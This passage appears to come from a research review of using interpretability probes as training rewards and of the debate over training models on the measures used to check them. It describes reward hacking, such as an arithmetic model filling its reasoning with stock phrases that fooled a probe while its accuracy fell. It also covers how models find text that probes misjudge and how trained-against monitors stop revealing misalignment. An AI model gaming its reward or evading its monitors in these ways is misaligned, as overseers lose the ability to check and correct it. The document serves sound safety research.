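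The trained model also stopped keeping true claims that the monitor had flagged by mistake. The original model kept them 29–44% of the time, depending on the run, while the trained model, choosing from 32 responses, never did. This is because a response that keeps a claim earns no reward, while even a poor correction earns 0.1 if it is legible and specific. As a result, the system wrongly changes about one true claim per answer. The 58% figure is already net of these mistakes, but the "keep" option no longer protects against false alarms.

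Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so a consistent error by Gemini would affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand to limit this risk. All the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the result may be weaker on other kinds of questions.

### What the reward costs

Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs, which cost $3,818 at $2.40 per GPU-hour. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,064, or 90 times as much, based on 32,768 responses per step, 300 steps and $35 per thousand searches.

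The comparison leaves out the cost of making the probes. Gemini graded about 659,000 corrections and retractions to provide labels for the probes. If each grading used one search at the same price, this would add about $23,000 and reduce the saving on a first run to roughly thirteenfold. The saving grows if the developer can reuse the probes in later runs.

A cheaper option would be to ask Gemma to grade its own responses. Prasad and colleagues compared this with the probes by using each method to choose among 256 responses from the untrained model. Choosing with the probes resolved 34% of the false claims the monitor had caught, while choosing with Gemma's written grades resolved 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written grades made the model hallucinate more. These results are good evidence that the probes are better judges, but their advantage may not come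 entirely from using activations, because the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's labels and Gemma's grading was not.

### Side effects

The model reduced its hallucinations while saying about as much as before. Without inserted corrections, it made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Gemini chose the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 999 comparisons, so their general quality had hardly changed. The model's output probabilities shifted more on false claims than on true ones, which suggests that training changed roughly the right thing, although the shift varied a lot between answers.

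Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by no more than one percentage point. The tenth, MMLU, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a drop this large is unlikely to be sampling noise, though a change in how the model formats its answers could also cause it.

The system did the clearest damage when it placed corrections in the text. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction near the start disrupted the rest of the answer. When asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model began by correcting a detail, then wrote that it had never heard of the case. It went on discussing the case while repeatedly retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues expect a stronger model, trained with corrections in the text, to avoid this.

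### Why the probes read a frozen copy

Let $\theta_0$ be the original model's weights, $\theta$ the current weights, $y$ a response and $p$ the probe. A developer can compute the reward in two ways:

$$r_{\text{frozen}}=p\big(\mathbf{h}_{\theta_0}(y)\big),\qquad r_{\text{live}}=p\big(\mathbf{h}_{\theta}(y)\big)$$

With a frozen copy, the same text always gets the same score, so the model can raise its reward only by writing something different. If the probe reads the model being trained, an update could change the activations without changing the text, and a false correction that scores 0.2 today might then score 0.8. The probe would then be useless as both a reward and a monitor.

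Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model does not stop the model in training from finding text that the probe misjudges. In Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a model penalised by a probe first learned to write reward hacks that the probe misjudged even on the original model's activations. The model shifted its own activations only later, and a frozen copy protects the probe only from that shift.

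Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 responses, based on activations from either the trained model or the frozen copy of the original. The chosen responses resolved 55.3% of the caught claims with the trained model's activations and 55.5% with the frozen copy's, so a developer can run the finished system without keeping the original model in memory.

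This test is less demanding than it looks because a single response, with no selection by the probes, already resolves about 52%. Even completely broken probes would have lowered the result by only about three points. The test also measures only how well the probes rank responses. As with frozen monitors after ordinary updates, the ranking can stay accurate while a fixed threshold starts to give different results.

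In the announcement, Prasad and colleagues conclude that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing its representations. The experiment can't establish this, because with a frozen copy, changing the representations earned no reward. It shows that 360 steps of training for better text left the probes usable. In the paper, they are more cautious, writing that further optimisation could plausibly make the safeguard fail. Whether developers should train on internal measures at all is disputed, even with such a safeguard.

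### Probes as rubric judges

The frozen model that supplies the activations doesn't have to be a copy of the one in training. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, read them from a separate, smaller model. Their task was answering science questions, each with a *rubric*, which is a list of criteria with weights. A linear probe on a frozen Qwen3-1.7B reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and gives the probability $p_j$ that the answer meets criterion $j$. With weights $w_j$, the reward is

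$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

If an answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 on criteria with weights 3 and 1, its reward is 0.8.

The probe agreed with GPT-4o much more closely than the same small model's written verdicts did. Xie and colleagues measured agreement on a fixed set of answers by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. The written verdicts scored 0.443 and the probe 0.835. Much of this gap comes from the probe's training on GPT-4o's labels, since the written verdicts rose to 0.708 when the model was fine-tuned on the same labels. The remaining gap suggests that the activations held information the model did not express well in words.

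They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with different judges supplying the reward, and had GPT-4o score the results on 100 new questions. The untrained model scored 0.232.

| Judge supplying the reward | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | Average reward late in training | GPT-4o's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on 1.7B model | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.643 |
| Probe on 8B model | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
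| Written verdicts of 8B model | 0.609 | 0.706 | 0.594 |

The model trained with the small probe scored highest, and judging took 10.7 times as long with the larger judge's written verdicts. Total training time differed much less (8.9 hours with the probe and 11.2 with the larger judge) because judging can run in parallel and is only one part of the work. The 95% intervals for the two scores overlap (0.573–0.708 for the probe and 0.523–0.662 for the larger judge), and there was only one training run per judge, so the safest conclusion is that the probe did about as well as the much larger judge. In a blind comparison, a human reviewer from the research team preferred the probe-trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 72 of 100 questions and preferred the untrained model's on 6, so the improvement over the untrained model is real.

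The 8B probe shows that accuracy on a fixed set of answers is not enough to make a good reward. Its scores matched GPT-4o's most closely, but using it as the reward produced the worst of the three models. This kind of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same question, and the 8B probe gave all of them nearly the same high score, which left the model with almost nothing to learn from. In the eight groups of four answers that Xie and colleagues examined, every reward was above 0.95. One answer from the resulting model repeated stray formatting text, and GPT-4o scored it zero.

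The small probe may also have scored answers too highly. Its average reward late in training was 0.911, well above the 0.643 that GPT-4o gave the finished model. The two numbers come from different questions, so the gap is only rough evidence, but one would expect such a gap if the model had begun to produce answers that the probe overrates.

### A student experiment in which the reward failed

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project report, gives a clear example of that failure. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. At the end of the model's reasoning, a linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.98 whether the answer would be correct. A program can check every answer, so they could see exactly when the probe was wrong.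 Using the probe to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

Using the same probe as the reward had the opposite effect:

| Training step | Probe score | Score from the checking program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The checking program's score fell by 25 points while the probe's score approached its maximum. A second run, which started from a model without earlier reinforcement learning, also failed, and accuracy on the first answer fell from 29.0% to 7.3%. In that run, the model learned to fill its reasoning with stock phrases such as "let me" and "step by step", which had often accompanied correct answers in the probe's training data. After reinforcement learning, every response contained at least three of the seven kinds of phrase that Yeung and Ramaswamy counted, whether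 or not the answer was right.

They also report that the probe's direction affected the model's answers after this training but not before. The evidence is weak. At one steering strength, the direction gave about eight more correct answers out of 97 than a random direction, but at double the strength it gave fewer.

The report describes the probe as safe when it serves as a *baseline* instead of a reward. In the version of reinforcement learning that they used, the model samples $G$ answers to a problem and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the average reward of the others. The proposal is to compare it with the average probe score $v_j$ of the others:

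$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}v_j$$

The update makes answer $i$ more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The reward $r_i$ comes from the checking program, and the subtracted term does not depend on answer $i$, so fooling the probe does not raise $A_i$. Averaged over many samples, the subtracted term has no effect on the update, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1 and so cannot all rise equally.

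This argument is sound, but Yeung and Ramaswamy never ran the experiment. The baseline also doesn't solve the original problem, because it still needs a program to check every answer. They did test two compromises, which have the same limitation. In one, they multiplied the probe's score by the program's score, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. In the other, they used the probe only to select which four of eight answers the model learned from. Accuracy did not collapse in either, but the gains of 2.8 and 1.5 points over ordinary training were not statistically significant.

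It is not clear why the same idea worked for hallucinations and failed for arithmetic. Freezing may be part of the reason, because the students replaced their "frozen" copy with the latest checkpoint at each round, while Goodfire kept the original. But stock phrases change the text itself, so a permanently frozen copy might have scored them just as highly. The probes' training data may matter more. Nearly three quarters of the corrections that Goodfire used to train its correction probe had failed, so its training data included many confident corrections that were wrong. The students suggest a similar remedy of training the probe on right and wrong solutions written in the same style.

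A developer can't tell success from failure by watching the probe's score, which rose steadily as the arithmetic model got worse. An independent check on a small sample would have revealed the problem by step 60. A similar check for hallucinations, with Gemini grading 1,000 responses every 30 steps, would cost about $350 over 300 steps at the search price above.

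## Should models be trained on the measures used to check them?

Training a model against a detector can make the detector less informative, so a developer who trains on an internal measure gives up some of its value as a check. Researchers disagree about whether this is ever worth doing. They have argued mostly in essays and online discussions, and there have been few experiments.

### The case against

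Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stated the basic objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly favours aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned ones that are harder to detect, and so works against interpretability.

In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned the objection into a rule, which Steven Byrnes quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Under the rule, developers may train a model only on its output, not on the method that produced the output or on the techniques used to study that method. Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique", because developers use them to find out that a model is misbehaving.

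The rule protects *held-out measures*, which a developer keeps out of training so that nothing in the process favours models that score well on them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for something similar, a future check of a model's internals that he compares to a medical scan. A doctor scans the patient, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see whether the drug is working. The second scan would be useless if the drug changed the image without treating the disease.

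Bronson Schoen gives a reason to keep internal measures in particular out of training. If training on outputs produces a model that only looks good from the outside, a developer can still examine its written reasoning, and then its activations. If the developer has trained on the activations too, there is nothing deeper to examine. Behavioural tests can't easily replace these checks, because models increasingly recognise them as tests.

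These arguments show that there is a risk but not how large it is. Yudkowsky says "partially" twice but gives no proportions. In *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), williawa agrees with his statement but argues that some methods might greatly reduce misalignment while doing little harm to interpretability. This harm differed between the two main experiments with probe rewards, since Goodfire's probes stayed useful after training and the arithmetic probe did not.

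### Choosing a model or training it

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), Matt MacDermott gives an example in which 10% of a developer's training runs produce an aligned model. An internal test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 finished models, 100 are aligned and 900 are misaligned, and 90 from each group pass. A developer who discards every model that fails and retrains until one passes therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned model. This takes between five and six runs on average.

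If the developer instead penalises failure during training, and every model passes as a result, the chance stays at 10%. MacDermott thinks this is the likely outcome, but it follows partly from his assumption that a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on a test may also produce more aligned models. Let $A$ mean that a model is aligned and $T$ that it passes. The odds that a passing model is aligned are

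$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\neg A\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \neg A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model that passes the test is aligned are $9\times\tfrac{1}{9}=1$, or 50%. Training on the test may reduce the first factor but increase the second. If it makes the test worthless, the first factor falls to 1, and training on the test is better only if it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to above 50%. For a weak test, which aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, the share would only have to rise above 18%. A developer therefore loses much more by training on an accurate measure than on a poor one.

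The reply also disputes the assumption that repeated runs are independent, since the same people design all of them with the same ideas. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer's methods produce an aligned model 20% of the time, and a 50% chance that they never do. The average is still 10%. A developer who keeps training until a model passes gets an aligned one 69% of the time in the first case and never in the second, or about 35% overall. Keeping the test out of training still beats the 10% that results if training on it makes it worthless, but by less than MacDermott's figures suggest. The gain is smaller still for a developer who can afford only one or two runs, because the first model may fail and there may be no money to train another.

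### The case for research

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that researchers should study this kind of training, though he doesn't know whether using it in frontier models would do more good than harm. He notes that all alignment training optimises an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees "no fundamental reason behaviour should be fine and internals should be forbidden". Internal measures may also make some goals easier to specify, such as behaving well for the right reasons and not because someone is watching.

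Schoen's argument directly answers the first point, because a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the internals. Nanda makes a better argument when he doubts that internal measures are good enough yet to be worth protecting. In February 2026 he trusted no existing lie detector and regarded Anthropic's use of internal measures in its system cards as experimental. Anthropic has since decoded the activations of several models into descriptions before release, but without full error rates for those descriptions, so Nanda's doubt is still reasonable.

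On an intermediate view, the harm depends on how robust the measure is compared with the misbehaviour it detects. Nanda expects interventions to work best when the model has another acceptable way to do well in training. For example, a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming malicious in general, so an intervention against general malice only has to be harder to overcome than learning to give the bad advice alone. If a model can pass its tests only by cheating, an intervention against cheating has to withstand the full pressure of training. In BLOCK-EM, misalignment returned with further training even though the model could still have learned the narrow behaviour alone, so having an alternative may not be enough for long.

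williawa makes a similar argument about rewards. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a task and an accurate probe flags 16 as reward hacks. Very few of the other 16 will be hacks that the probe missed, so nearly all the attempts that training reinforces are honest. This is a good reason to expect the first updates to help. It doesn't show that the probe will stay accurate, and williawa concedes that the argument probably fails for a superintelligent model working against the probe.

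Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are right about language models, unless interpretability becomes thorough enough to detect every problematic thought. But he thinks the human brain already does something similar safely. A person can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to the person's learned beliefs. In his account, rewards update what a person wants and prediction errors update what the person believes, so the reward doesn't directly change the beliefs it is computed from.

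A language model has no such division between beliefs and desires, and nobody has shown how to build one at a competitive cost. Byrnes also weakened his claim a few days after publishing it, adding that rewards could still reinforce a deceptive plan that the measure misses. He calls the approach "not-obviously-doomed", which supports studying a different kind of AI system more than it supports training current models on their internals.

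### Goodfire and the commercial objection

Goodfire is developing such training as a business. Tom McGrath, one of its founders, describes the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). The aim of *intentional design* is to see what a model would learn from each example and let the developer choose which parts it keeps. In his illustration, a model trains on mathematics solutions written in pirate slang. Ordinary training teaches both the mathematics and the slang. Goodfire estimates how the example would affect feature $i$ of a sparse autoencoder by computing

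$$g_i=\operatorname{mean}_t\left[f_{i,t}\;\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\mathbf{h}_t}\right]$$

Here $f_{i,t}$ is the feature's activity at token $t$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. A negative value means that strengthening the feature would lower the loss, so training tends to strengthen it. A developer could then keep the changes related to mathematics and discard those related to pirates.

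McGrath warns that simply deleting the pirate component from the gradient fails. This is consistent with the experiments in which editing the gradient barely reduced misalignment. He says other algorithms work and groups them under the principle of "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that computes gradients), but he does not describe them in the essay. His main published evidence is the hallucination experiment with a frozen copy.

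*Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) asks whether choosing among parts of an update differs from penalising bad thoughts, and leaves the question open. The two are equivalent under Mowshowitz's rule, because in both cases the developer uses T to decide what the model learns. If we apply the held-out argument instead, the answer depends on whether the process favours models whose features look good, which would have to be measured for each algorithm.

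Goodfire has a large financial interest in the answer. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, it announced intentional design alongside a $150 million funding round that valued the company at $1.25 billion. One critic who replied to Nanda said the objection was to helping frontier AI companies train on model internals for money, and had never been to research as such. Nanda doubted that this was Goodfire's main plan, because there are only about five such customers and each could probably reproduce the work itself. The critic could not see where else enough profit would come from. McGrath writes that any solution would need extensive testing before anyone used it near a frontier training run.

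Schoen's concern doesn't depend on Goodfire's intentions. He expects AI companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it damages their ability to check models, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily test for such damage, and that this testing is a high priority. He also expected the difficulty of changing frontier training systems to delay adoption. That difficulty is weak protection against the use of probe rewards, because another commenter estimated that adding one would take a few days, and Nanda agreed that it would be only "fairly annoying" to do.

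### How strongly each use selects for a good reading

A measure can influence training in several ways, and Mowshowitz's rule does not distinguish between them. The table ranks them by how strongly each favours a model whose internal reading looks good.

| Use of the measure | What it influences | Selection for a good reading |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between finished runs | Which of a few models the developer keeps | Weakest |
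| Filtering data before training | Which examples the model learns from | Weak |
| Steering activations | The conditions under which the model learns | Indirect, but can distort the reading |
| Reward | Which of the model's answers become more likely | Strong |
| Gradients through the probe | How each weight changes | Strongest |

**Choosing between finished runs** selects only among models that were trained without the measure. A developer who keeps the best of eight models applies the measure in one choice, whereas reinforcement learning on the measure would apply it at every step. The selection pressure grows if the developer also uses the results to design the next run. In a proposal from the discussion of williawa's essay, which goes a little further, the developer watches an internal measure of reward hacking, stops the run when the measure rises, repairs the tasks that the model was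 exploiting, and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. No update rewards a low reading, but a developer who does this many times is still selecting for runs in which the measure stays low.

**Filtering data** also puts little pressure on the reading if the developer scores the examples once, with a fixed model, before training. The model may still learn from bad examples that the filter missed. In reinforcement learning, repeatedly filtering the model's own answers amounts to giving a reward of 1 to answers that pass and 0 to the rest, so it should be treated as a reward.

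It is unclear whether **steering** counts as training on the measure. The loss doesn't reward a good reading, but preventative steering against evil still made the reading along the evil direction misleadingly good, so that direction couldn't be used as a held-out check.

Using the measure as a reward applies it at every update, often hundreds or thousands of times. Reading the activations from a frozen copy of the model reduces the pressure on the measure. williawa ranks this as safer than reading them from the model being trained, and ranks Byrnes's separation of beliefs from desires as safer still.

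**Passing gradients through the probe** means including the probe's score in the loss and calculating how each weight should change to improve that score. williawa considers this the worst option. BLOCK-EM and the penalty on displacement along the refusal direction are both methods of this kind, and with either one, the penalised readings could look good while the model remained unsafe.

The order is a rough guide, because the strength of each use matters too. A small penalty applied for ten steps could select less strongly than choosing the best of a thousand runs. Researchers disagree about the last two rows. One participant in the discussion of Nanda's essay expects rewards to damage many probes, whereas a gradient would damage only one. Nanda says nobody knows, but considers rewards less worrying.

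He is more confident about refitting the probe every hundred steps or so, which could accompany either. Refitting probably makes the training more effective. But the training then affects whether any probe of that kind can read the trait, so a developer may be unable to fit a new one afterwards.

### When a second measure is an independent check

A developer could train on some measures and hold others back. How much the others reveal depends on whether they fail in the same cases, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) emphasises. In MacDermott's example, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models pass the first test. Suppose a second test has the same accuracy:

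| Misaligned models that passed the first test | Aligned models passing both | Misaligned models passing both | Chance that a model passing both is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second test catches 90% | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Second test catches half | 81 | 45 | 64% |
| Both tests pass exactly the same models | 90 | 90 | 50% |

The difference matters more once the developer has trained on the first test. If every model now passes that test and 10% are aligned, passing an independent second test still raises a model's chance of being aligned to 50%, while passing a second test that training has affected just as much leaves it at 10%.

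Two linear probes for deception, fitted to the same labelled examples at neighbouring layers, would probably make many of the same mistakes, so keeping one out of training does not make it independent of the other. Nanda guesses that a developer who trains against a frozen probe can probably fit a new one to the finished model. He adds that if linear probes fail, non-linear probes or probes for other concepts may still work.

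McGrath proposes using different tools for training and for the final check. Tools used in training run at every step, so they need to use little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. The final check happens once, so it can use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, or *activation oracles*, which are networks that answer questions about another model's activations. He acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so a change that makes one fail may make others fail too. He puts more hope in activation oracles because they can detect more complicated patterns, but their error rates are unknown, which makes them a poor final check.

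*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a rule that needs no second measure. The developer evaluates the model before training it on internal measures, trusts the later version no more than the earlier one, and makes both equally available. A good reading after such training therefore doesn't count as evidence of safety. However, the training could make the model worse, and the earlier evaluation would not reveal it.

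Held-out measures also become less reliable with use. Each time developers reject a model because of a measure and change their methods in response, they select a little for models that pass it. MacDermott accepts this but notes that, in machine learning, choosing models with a separate validation set causes far less of this problem than training on the data does. One participant in the discussion of williawa's essay concludes that developers should train on a measure once it has almost no value left as a check. They would then need a new measure to check the result.
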